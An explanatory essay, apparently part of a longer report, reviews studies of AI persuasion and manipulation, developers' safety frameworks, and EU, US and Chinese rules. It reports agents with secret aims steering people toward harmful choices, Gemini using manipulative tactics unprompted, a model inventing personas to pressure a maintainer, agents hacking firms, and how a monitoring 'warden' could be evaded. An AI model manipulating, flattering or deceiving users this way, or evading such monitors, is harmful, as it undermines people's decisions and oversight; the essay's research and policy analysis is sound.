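Guessing rarely works. Suppose a persuader picks a fact at random six times, sometimes repeating itself. The chance that it reveals both helpful facts and neither harmful one is

(7/9)⁶ − 2 × (6/9)⁶ + (5/9)⁶ ≈ 7.5%

The first term is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the other two remove the cases in which a helpful fact never comes up.

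Moore and colleagues ran the game in two versions. The persuader could see what the listener knew and valued in one version, and had to find out by asking in the other. The first listener was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. It always chose the policy that best fitted its values and the facts it had, so flattery and impassioned appeals had no effect on it.

When OpenAI's o3 could see the program's beliefs and values, it succeeded in 65% of games, while people succeeded in 22%. When the persuader had to discover them by asking, o3 succeeded in only 6%, no better than chance, while people succeeded in 29%. In that version, o3 asked too few questions and revealed too many facts, averaging 4.7 questions and 5.3 facts per game, while people averaged 6.1 and 2.5.

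The researchers then replaced the program with human listeners, whom they paid to choose as if they held a given set of values. In the games where the persuader had to discover those values, o3 succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 34% for human persuaders. The same model had failed with the program, so the change of listener must explain the difference. People may volunteer more information than the program did, and a confident, well-written message can sway them even when it doesn't address what they want.

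In a third experiment, people chose according to their own views, and o3 again did better than human persuaders. With human listeners, though, its lead was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see information about the listener, so understanding may still help.

The evidence has other limits. In nearly half of the completed games with role-playing listeners, the listener's first choice did not match the assigned values, and the researchers had to discard those games. o3 also dates from April 2025. GPT-5 later did well at working out how deeply an opponent was reasoning, so newer models might also be better at discovering what a listener wants. The results show that o3 could persuade people without that skill, but they don't rule out that the skill would have helped.

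Models are also good at sounding as if they understand. Dönmez and Falenska had three older models reply to posts from r/ChangeMyView, and compared these with human replies that had changed the poster's mind. Nearly every model reply contained an expression of trust, often the phrase "I understand your perspective". Such expressions were among the rarest features of the human replies. Even so, people who read both kinds thought the model's reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases. The posters never saw the models' replies, so this figure measures how persuasive the replies looked to other people. In the Save the Children experiment, the AI did persuade people, and they also rated it more empathetic than the canvassers.

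### Getting people to act

Changing the opinion someone reports on a scale is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects from nuclear war to the treatment of pigs. A conversation of about seven minutes with a model instructed to get their signature made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

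Facts mattered less here than in the contests with debaters. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was one of the best at changing their attitudes but the worst at getting their signatures. It raised signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 points for helping people plan exactly when and how they would act.

The best result, 23.7 points, came from a model that could use any of the strategies and adapt during the conversation. Deciding which strategy suits someone is a task for a person model, so this weakly suggests that understanding people helps. But the gain over the best single strategy was only 2.5 points, and it might have come from combining several strategies rather than choosing well among them.

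The researchers found no link between how far a strategy changed attitudes and how many signatures it won. The eight strategies won fairly similar numbers of signatures, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The changes in attitude came mainly from people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. To get people to act, an AI system may only need to find sympathisers and prompt them. Recruiting human proxies this way would be much easier than converting opponents.

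Chatbots can also shift financial choices. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade were less effective. Insight into individuals can hardly explain the chatbot's influence, since the worse fund was worse for everyone.

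AI agents with hidden aims can also influence people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss purchases and personal conflicts with an AI agent. Neutral agents had instructions to help, while manipulative agents secretly tried to steer people towards a harmful option. In the financial decisions, 62% of people with a manipulative agent moved towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those with a neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The researchers gave a third kind of agent explicit psychological tactics, but it was no more effective than the one with only the hidden aim.

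Talking to an AI doesn't always change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how they would split £97 with a malaria charity if they won it in a lottery. They liked ChatGPT's advice better than another person's, but neither changed their decisions. An adviser may have less influence when talking a decision over than when arguing for one side, or people may be less willing to give away £97 than £1.

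### Experts and a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the important decisions. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the same study, describes how Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 specialists in working out cause and effect from data. The specialists used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or drop an advice scheme.

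The analysis in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four decisions that each had two defensible answers. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each decision, a coin toss determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that answer honestly, and the specialists did not know that it had been assigned a side.

They chose the agent's answer 86% of the time. If the coin toss had made no difference, they would have done so about half the time. Reversing the agent's position changed the chance that they chose a given answer by about

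0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72

or 72 percentage points. Specialists who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent needed no insight into the people it was working with, since it would have made the same case to anyone. The specialists also had good reason to trust it. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. More experienced specialists did not reliably resist its influence. The specialists were in much the same position as the politician who believes his AI system because it was right about the infrastructure bill.

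Following the agent may also have been sensible. Someone who thinks two methods are about equally good loses little by accepting a suggestion, and might have done the same for a human colleague, but the study had no human colleague for comparison. A smaller weakness is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). Another is that the agent's position on the final recommendation had a weaker effect, 17 points, which could have been chance.

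But the agent didn't need to win that last argument to influence the final recommendation. Its randomly chosen positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Checking only whether the agent had pushed a conclusion would have missed most of its influence.

The same influence could also make separate experts look as if they agree independently. Two analysts who each chose between two methods at random would agree half the time. If each has an agent with the same preference, and each follows it 86% of the time, they will agree

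0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76%

of the time. A developer could produce that effect across a whole profession without its model knowing anything about any of the analysts.

### The same model with and without a past

An AI and a human differ in speed, knowledge and patience as well as understanding, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of understanding. To do that, researchers would have to use the same model throughout and change only what it knows about the person. They could randomly assign volunteers to three groups and have them talk to the model for several weeks. In the first group, the model would have months of each volunteer's past conversations, used with permission. In the second, it would have no history. In the third, it would have the history of someone else of the same age, sex and politics, with the names removed, to separate the effect of knowing the individual from the effect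 of knowing their demographic group.

The model would have to use the same number of words and factual claims in every group, so that it could not persuade people just by saying more. The researchers would also ask it to predict each person's answers and choices before it tried to change their mind. If having people's histories made the model much better at predicting them but no better at persuading them, the claim that understanding leads to influence would look weak. The test should also include decisions with more than a pound at stake, and the researchers should check the results again months later.

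Such an experiment would have to be large. For a good (80%) chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two groups, researchers need roughly

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

people in each, where σ is the standard deviation of the changes in opinion. If σ is 20 points, detecting a 5-point benefit from personal history takes about 256 people per group, but detecting a 1-point benefit takes 6,400.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a small study of sycophancy, rather than persuasion, that compared five models with and without two weeks of context from 38 people's own conversations. The models often agreed with users more when they had the context, and for three of the five, a condensed profile of the user produced the largest increase. One model showed no significant change.

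A long history with someone might make a model more likely to confirm what she already thinks than to change her mind. A company or campaign that wanted to change her mind would have to train this tendency out of the model.

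## What developers would have to measure and limit

A developer can test how strongly its model influences people before anyone outside the company uses it. The leading developers disagree about how much this matters, particularly about whether a model could ever be too manipulative to release.

### Whether manipulation belongs on the list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the gravest risks from its models and the rules OpenAI follows to manage them. Persuasion was on the first list in December 2023, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The list now covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

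OpenAI did not explain in the announcement which condition persuasion fails. It may be the last one, since most changes of opinion fade. But a coup or a stolen election would be hard to reverse even after the persuasion wore off. Persuasion is also difficult to measure, and Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Difficulty of measurement would be an awkward reason to drop a risk, because the company would stop tracking the dangers it understands least. However, a limit can't stop a release if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it.

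Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company still has written instructions for how its models should behave, restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations. But none of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back.

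Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for testing even mild manipulation: small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

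Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its equivalent rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it did not think anyone understood the ability well enough yet. It has since published research on how Claude influences users and experts, but publishing research does not commit a company to limit what it releases.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks. Its definition of harmful manipulation centres on organised campaigns, such as influence operations and election interference, and its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Harm from flattery and attachment fits these definitions poorly. For example, if a chatbot talked 100 million users into wasting $10 each, they would lose $1 billion,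 but not in a single incident. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said the Preparedness Framework, which did not track persuasion, was still the foundation of its approach.

The new document sets out three tiers of ability for cybersecurity but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. Akbulut and colleagues want tests before release for two reasons: developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour at that stage, and, in their view, an attempt to manipulate someone is wrong even if it fails.

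OpenAI's view makes most sense for mass persuasion. Velez and colleagues found that covert arguments in everyday use had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, so a laboratory test could badly overstate a model's effect on the public. Monitoring would help much less against a model that misled one minister, or the developer's own staff, because the damage might be done before anyone checked.

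### How a threshold works

A threshold describes an ability and commits the company to safeguards once tests indicate that a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. A model with "High" ability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A "Critical" model could open new routes, and it needs safeguards even during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

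OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. These can require extra computing, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20% for the new monitoring.

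As that title indicates, the rules were changing in August 2026, and the people applying them may have been changing too. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

A threshold for persuasion is harder to write. In 2023 OpenAI set the High level at the persuasive power of a successful politician, and the Critical level at content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. There is no accepted test for either. A threshold at the level of professional canvassers would be testable, and the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that models have already passed it in text conversations. If the threshold were influence over real elections, models might still be far below it, so a company could reach opposite conclusions about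 the same model by choosing a different test.

OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. It also treats the ability a model shows in a single test as the least the model can do. If OpenAI applied the same caution to persuasion, it would probably need safeguards already.

### Gemini against a set of cards

Akbulut and colleagues provide an example of a serious test of manipulation. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each person considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement and gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100.

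About a third of the participants then read cards with short arguments. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had secret instructions to push one side. For half of these people, Gemini was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as frightening them or making them feel guilty. For the other half, it had the same secret aim but was told not to deceive anyone or make up facts. The cards were one-sided too, so the experiments measured the added effect of a conversation with Gemini over reading one-sided arguments.

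Afterwards, people could sign a petition about the policy and donate part of a bonus of about $3, stake a smaller bonus on their investment plan, or give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement. The researchers had made up the charities, funds and supplements, and told people so at the end.

Gemini was most effective with investments, where both versions changed more preferences than the cards did and got more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, both changed more opinions and made people more willing to sign the petition, but neither had a detectable effect on donations. The results were weakest for supplements. The manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had.

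Part of the difference between subjects may come from the cards. The study reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of a change after talking to Gemini with the odds after reading cards. Suppose Gemini changes 50% of people's minds on two subjects, while the cards change 30% on one and 45% on the other. The odds ratios are

(0.5 / 0.5) / (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 2.3

(0.5 / 0.5) / (0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 1.2

Gemini did equally well on both subjects, but it looks far more dangerous on the first. In the real study, the supplement cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other customers. A company that set its threshold at an odds ratio of 2 would also have to set a fixed baseline to compare the model with.

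Results from India differed from British or American results in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model's test results with British voters will hold for Indian patients.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

The researchers also measured how often Gemini tried to manipulate people. They had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including false promises, social pressure and made-up urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of messages from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% from the other version.

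The second figure is larger than it looks. If each message had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, the chance of meeting at least one in five messages would be

1 − 0.912⁵ ≈ 37%

In practice the tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share lower. Still, the model had no orders to use them.

The less manipulative version used manipulative tactics in 71% fewer messages, but the researchers detected no difference in how many people the two versions persuaded on public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while turning people against an outside group and making them doubt their surroundings were associated with more.

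These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. Gemini may have tried to frighten people mainly when they were already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. But the comparison between the two versions does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. That comparison means a developer could train away most of the obvious tactics, report a much better score, and leave the model about as persuasive as before.

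Counting manipulative tactics also misses honest influence, which Binder thinks would probably be enough to make a sufficiently intelligent model superhumanly persuasive. For example, a search for guilt, fear and false urgency might find nothing in the conversations between Claude Code and the specialists who followed its randomly chosen advice.

### Models persuading models

Recruiting 10,000 people for every new model takes a lot of time and money. OpenAI wants automated tests that are fast enough for frequent releases, and several research groups have built tests of manipulation that need no human participants. DarkBench checks a model's replies for flattery and attempts to keep the user talking, and PersuSafety checks whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks. Such tests can catch bad behaviour cheaply, but they cannot show whether that behaviour would influence anyone.

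In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues measured persuasion by having models try to change the opinions of other models. They tested ten recent models and found that those trained to reason through problems were much more persuasive than earlier generations. They also developed a training method that reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62.36% without harming the models' general abilities.

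Liu and colleagues present the method as a remedy for "persuasion vulnerabilities", so it seems to protect the model being persuaded. That would help an AI agent negotiating on someone's behalf, but it would not protect a person from a persuasive chatbot.

There is also good reason to doubt that models can stand in for people. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. In Moore and colleagues' policy game, a developer who had o3 question only the program, never a person, would have concluded that o3 was harmless.

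### What the tests leave out

The conversations in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments were short, and participants had no history with Gemini. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment grew over four weeks while the appeal of a friendly chatbot shrank, so a single session would have been misleading about both. DeepMind's experiments also did not cover companionship, romance or mental health, where attachment matters most. A developer could run a month-long version, but would have to delay the release by a month or release the model before knowing the result.

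The experiments also paired one person with one model. Mythos 5 invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer, and testing one conversation at a time cannot detect that. A developer could test for it safely by putting volunteers in a group chat where some members might be AI agents working together, then comparing the volunteers' decisions with those of volunteers who faced one agent.

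Linch worries that persuasion could entrench preferences people would not have reached after better reflection. Measuring people's views before and after a conversation cannot distinguish this from ordinary learning. Researchers would have to later show people the arguments the model left out and check whether they still held the new view.

None of these tests measures the ability at the centre of Kosinski's warning, which is how accurately a model predicts people. It would be fairly easy to add. Before each conversation, Gemini could estimate the chance that this person would sign the petition, and the researchers could compare its estimates with what people did. The usual measure is the average squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the person signs and 0 if not. Suppose 30% of people sign. Someone who knows nothing about individuals and estimates 30% for everybody has an average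 error of

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

If Gemini's error were 0.18, it would have removed only about 14% of the uncertainty about individuals (1 − 0.18 / 0.21). The researchers could repeat the test with more of each person's history and include friends or professional interviewers for comparison. A steep rise in the percentage of uncertainty removed from one generation of models to the next would be an early warning, even if the models had not yet become more persuasive.

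The test would intrude on people's privacy, since it needs their personal histories and a record of what they went on to do. It could also lead developers to start training models to score well. Advertisers would be at least as interested as safety researchers in a public ranking of which model best predicts individuals.

### Limits and what they cost

Monitoring after release, which OpenAI favours, has to find rare cases among a huge number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues found severe distortion of a user's view of reality in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. Suppose an automatic monitor catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In every 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 68 real cases and 999 false ones, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct. At 100 million conversations a day, it would flag over a million, far too many for people to check. The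 company would also be reading many private conversations that involve nothing dangerous.

Training against flattery has to overcome the tendency to flatter that human ratings create. In the earlier example of the mediocre poems, a developer could cancel the 0.2 advantage of undeserved praise, but someone would have to decide which poems deserved praise. A penalty on all praise would teach the model to be harsh about good poems too. The developer might also lose users who enjoy being flattered.

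Another option is to slow the model down and shorten its replies. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, an AI limited in this way performed less well but still matched coached champion debaters. The same limits would frustrate users who wanted help fixing a program or reading a contract. A developer could apply them only when a model argues about politics or money, but would then need a reliable way to recognise those conversations. Users would also get fewer facts on subjects where they may need them most.

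Developers could also show users what a model has inferred about them, as Chen, Wu and colleagues did with their dashboard. This would help a user notice biased answers, but it would also put guesses about her health or sexuality, some of them wrong, on a screen that others might see. It would also do little about persuasion that requires no insight, such as the promotion of the worse fund in Greubel and colleagues' experiment.

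Limiting memory would restrict the person model more directly. A chatbot that forgot each conversation could not build up years of knowledge about someone's fears and habits, and the small study of models with and without users' histories suggests that it might also flatter less. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, though, memory made almost no difference to how much people liked the chatbot. Without memory, people who use a chatbot to manage an illness or learn a language would also have to explain themselves every time.

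A narrower limit would let the model remember facts a user needs for a task, such as her medicines, but require it to delete what it had inferred about her moods and weaknesses. The two are hard to separate because a list of medicines that includes an antidepressant reveals something about her mood, and the model can infer more from how she writes her next message.

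## What laws, institutions and individuals could do

A developer that limits its own model can't stop a rival from selling one without limits, so some defences have to come from outside the companies. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) describes the kind of case these defences would have to address. A nurse has told her employer's AI platform about her poor sleep, her burnout and the cost of her divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate. When she asks the chatbot whether to take them, it can predict which argument is most likely to sway her, and she can't tell whether its answer serves her interests or the hospital's.

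### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. A company that breaks this ban, which is in Article 5, risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets them all:

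1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. Those techniques are meant to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect. They must noticeably weaken her ability to make an informed decision and lead her to one she would not otherwise have made.
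4. The result is significant harm to her or someone else, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique, through the changed behaviour, to the harm.

The nurse would probably lose her case. If the chatbot truthfully tells her that three shifts would cover her overdue bills, that looks like lawful persuasion. The guidelines borrow from consumer law the principle that accurate information can still mislead, so it might count against the hospital if the chatbot said nothing about her exhaustion. But a regulator would still have to show that she would otherwise have refused, and that a few badly paid shifts did her significant harm. Suppose the regulator has an 80% chance of proving each of the three contested conditions and the causal link, and that these chances are independent. The chance of proving everything is then

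0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, because the fines are so high.

The ban also covers unintended manipulation. The guidelines mention that a system can learn to manipulate from human feedback, which is also how models learn to flatter. A wellbeing chatbot that pushed users to exercise without rest or water could break the law even if its maker only wanted them to be healthy. However, a maker that took proper precautions may escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental. Authorities normally ask how an average person would react, but when manipulation is personalised they may consider the particular person instead. This matters for Kosinski's warning, because a message aimed at one woman's weak point might have no effect on the average person.

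Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban does not cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting lonely people may still break the general ban on manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that both bans set a high threshold with some very subjective elements.

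National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone affected can complain to them. But the nurse would first have to suspect something was wrong. Journalists and rivals can expose a dishonest advertisement because they can see it, whereas Lachman points out that a private, personalised conversation leaves nothing for a watchdog to find.

### Looking for the danger before anyone complains

The EU also requires the makers of the most advanced models to look for large-scale dangers themselves. A code of practice, which the European Commission calls voluntary, describes how they can meet this legal duty. Companies that follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If a risk is unacceptable, they have to reduce it and assess it again.

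The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets can be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so a company should consider a single minister as well as the electorate. The company can act before anyone can prove an injury. Under the code, companies should also show that their test results are a good guide to what happens outside the test. This is very difficult for persuasion, because an effect that is large in one open conversation may almost vanish in everyday use.

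Since 2 August 2026, the EU has had the power to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the EU's AI Office was getting 38 more people and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The office's first big test, however, is about hacking. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

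Another European law may matter more for everyday flattery. In August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services that face stricter scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Services on that list must assess and reduce risks to elections and users' mental wellbeing, even if those risks don't meet the conditions of Article 5.

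### Rules for artificial companions

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York also requires the chatbot to remind users that it is not human at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. California requires a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was, and regular reminders to take a break for users the company knows are minors. Neither law forbids companies from making adults attached to their products.

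*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares these laws with a draft of China's rules. The American approach treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users choose what kind of relationship to have with it, except in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build protection into the product.

China's final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains them article by article. Companies may not flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or emotionally manipulate them into decisions against their own interests. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. If a user seems addicted, the service must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. All users must be able to leave easily. A service must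 pass a safety assessment before launch, and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

These rules deal with flattery and attachment much more directly than Article 5 does. But fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), too little to matter much to a large company, so the main deterrent is an order to close the service. The rules also don't cover work assistants, educational services or chatbots that answer factual questions, unless they provide continuing emotional interaction. That line is hard to draw because many people use general chatbots for company. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* also finds the distinction blurred in practice. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for unclear definitions and for classifying vulnerable people too crudely, and propose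 also taking a user's mental state into account.

To do that, a company would have to assess every user's mental state. The existing rules already require services to notice extreme emotions and signs of addiction, which takes a fairly good model of each user. The same rules ban content that violates "socialist core values", which shows how a government can use rules meant to protect users' mental health to restrict the opinions they see.

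### What the chatbot worked out for itself

The nurse told the platform about her divorce, but the platform may have inferred that she was close to quitting. Privacy law in Europe and California can cover such an inference. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information relating to an identifiable person, which is broad enough to include a guess about her. California's privacy law explicitly covers inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychology or behaviour.

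This works best if the company has written the guess down. The nurse could then ask to see a profile listing her as "likely to resign", and in many cases have it deleted. But a chatbot can make the same guess again whenever it rereads her messages, using internal numbers that nobody normally stores or looks at. Deleting the messages would protect her better, and China's rules give users of companion services that right. It still wouldn't remove what the model has learned about exhausted nurses in general, which comes from other people's writing and is not information about her.

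The GDPR may cover some kinds of influence that Article 5 of the AI Act does not. It requires companies to handle personal data fairly, and European regulators regard manipulative design as a breach of that duty. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling voters for political messages could significantly affect them under the GDPR without causing them "significant harm" under the AI Act.

### Telling people what they are dealing with

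Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to make it clear when people are talking to a chatbot. This probably won't make chatbots much less persuasive. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the AI persuaded people even after a warning that it would try to, and in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence. A warning may work better on people who are free to leave.

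Attachment doesn't depend on mistaking the chatbot for a person either. The people in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to a chatbot and still became sadder about losing it. The Centre for Future Generations explains that people respond socially to human-like behaviour automatically, even when they know it comes from a machine.

Disclosing that a persuader is an AI takes away its false credentials. The accounts in the Reddit experiment could not have posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor if every post had carried an AI label. Romance scams depend even more on pretending to be human, but the gangs that run them will ignore a disclosure law.

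A more ambitious proposal comes from Hargadon (2026), in *AI Is Building Secret Models of Human Behavior*. Companies would have to disclose what their systems assume about how people think, how features such as memory and praise shape users' behaviour, and when the system is steering someone's beliefs. Hargadon has in mind systems that represent a user with explicit numbers. One such number might describe how much less she values a reward for each day she has to wait. If she values it 10% less per day, a reward of $100 in a week is worth

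100 × 0.9⁷ ≈ $48

to her today. A seller who knew this could offer her $50 now and keep the difference. She would clearly benefit from knowing that the seller had made that estimate.

Most chatbots have no such list of numbers that their developers could publish. Their person models are spread through billions of internal values that the developers can only partly read. Hargadon argues that a company's refusal to disclose proves that it has such a model and uses it, but a company might also refuse because it has nothing readable to show or wants to protect a trade secret. The part about steering is easier to put into practice. The hospital could be required to tell the nurse that it had instructed the chatbot to fill shifts, which would answer her most important question without anyone having to interpret the model.

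### A second model that listens in

A user could get a specific warning at the moment she needs it, instead of a general one at the start. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people, each of whom made four decisions while talking to an AI. They chose which of two candidates to hire, how much of their computer to open to a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. The AI was honest in two of the conversations, chosen at random, and in the other two it had a secret aim, such as getting access to all the person's files or selling the fund with the high broker's fee.

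Some of the participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation. After each of the AI's messages, the warden either stayed silent or sent the participant a private note. It told one participant that the coding assistant was asking for all her personal files when it only had to build a website. The warden could not block anything, and it was a weaker model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) than the manipulator (Gemini 3 Flash).

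People made the choice the manipulative AI was promoting 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden helped most with investments, where it cut the manipulator's success rate by 45 percentage points, and least with hiring, where the 19-point drop could have been chance. Each of these comparisons rests on only about 60 conversations. Some people would have made the worse choice without any manipulation, so the 65.4% overstates the manipulator's effect.

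The warden sometimes distrusted honest advice too. It mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering, and it encouraged some investors' fear of the worst case when the honest AI was recommending the fund with the best expected return. Overall, people with a warden made the right decision with an honest AI 8.6 points less often. If being manipulated and rejecting good advice are equally costly, the warden breaks even when a share p of conversations is manipulative, where

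35.0 × p = 8.6 × (1 − p)

p ≈ 20%

Probably far fewer than a fifth of ordinary conversations are that manipulative. If manipulation does ten times as much harm as losing good advice, the break-even share falls to about 2.4%. These figures may slightly underrate the warden, since some of the decisions counted as wrong were sensible. For example, people offered the coding assistant individual files instead of a whole folder. Still, a warden makes more sense for someone about to move her savings than for someone asking for a recipe.

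In some conversations the manipulator also received the person's personality scores and answers about her knowledge of technology and money. The extra information made no significant difference in any of the four situations, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

A warden is an AI adviser too, and people would need some reason to trust it. In this study, Google made both models. If a developer's models were misaligned, its wardens might be too. A company with a warden on every phone could influence people by choosing what to warn them about. Wachowiak and colleagues also worry that a warden might be more suspicious of some values or groups than others, and that it would have to read people's private conversations.

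Their simulations partly answer this. When models played the people being manipulated, the manipulator succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with a strong one. Gemma 3 4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, was one of the best at stopping manipulators without spoiling honest advice. A user could therefore choose a warden from a different maker and keep her conversations on her own machine. An independent laboratory could test wardens on planted manipulation and publish how often each one missed it or raised a false alarm.

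However, the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did. The manipulator's general instructions also didn't mention a warden, whereas a real manipulator could practise against popular wardens until it found a way past them.

### Teaching people to resist

Psychologists have tried to "inoculate" people against manipulation by showing them weakened examples of its techniques in advance. This tends to help people recognise the techniques, but the benefit fades without reminders. There is much less evidence on whether inoculation would protect someone during a long conversation with a capable chatbot.

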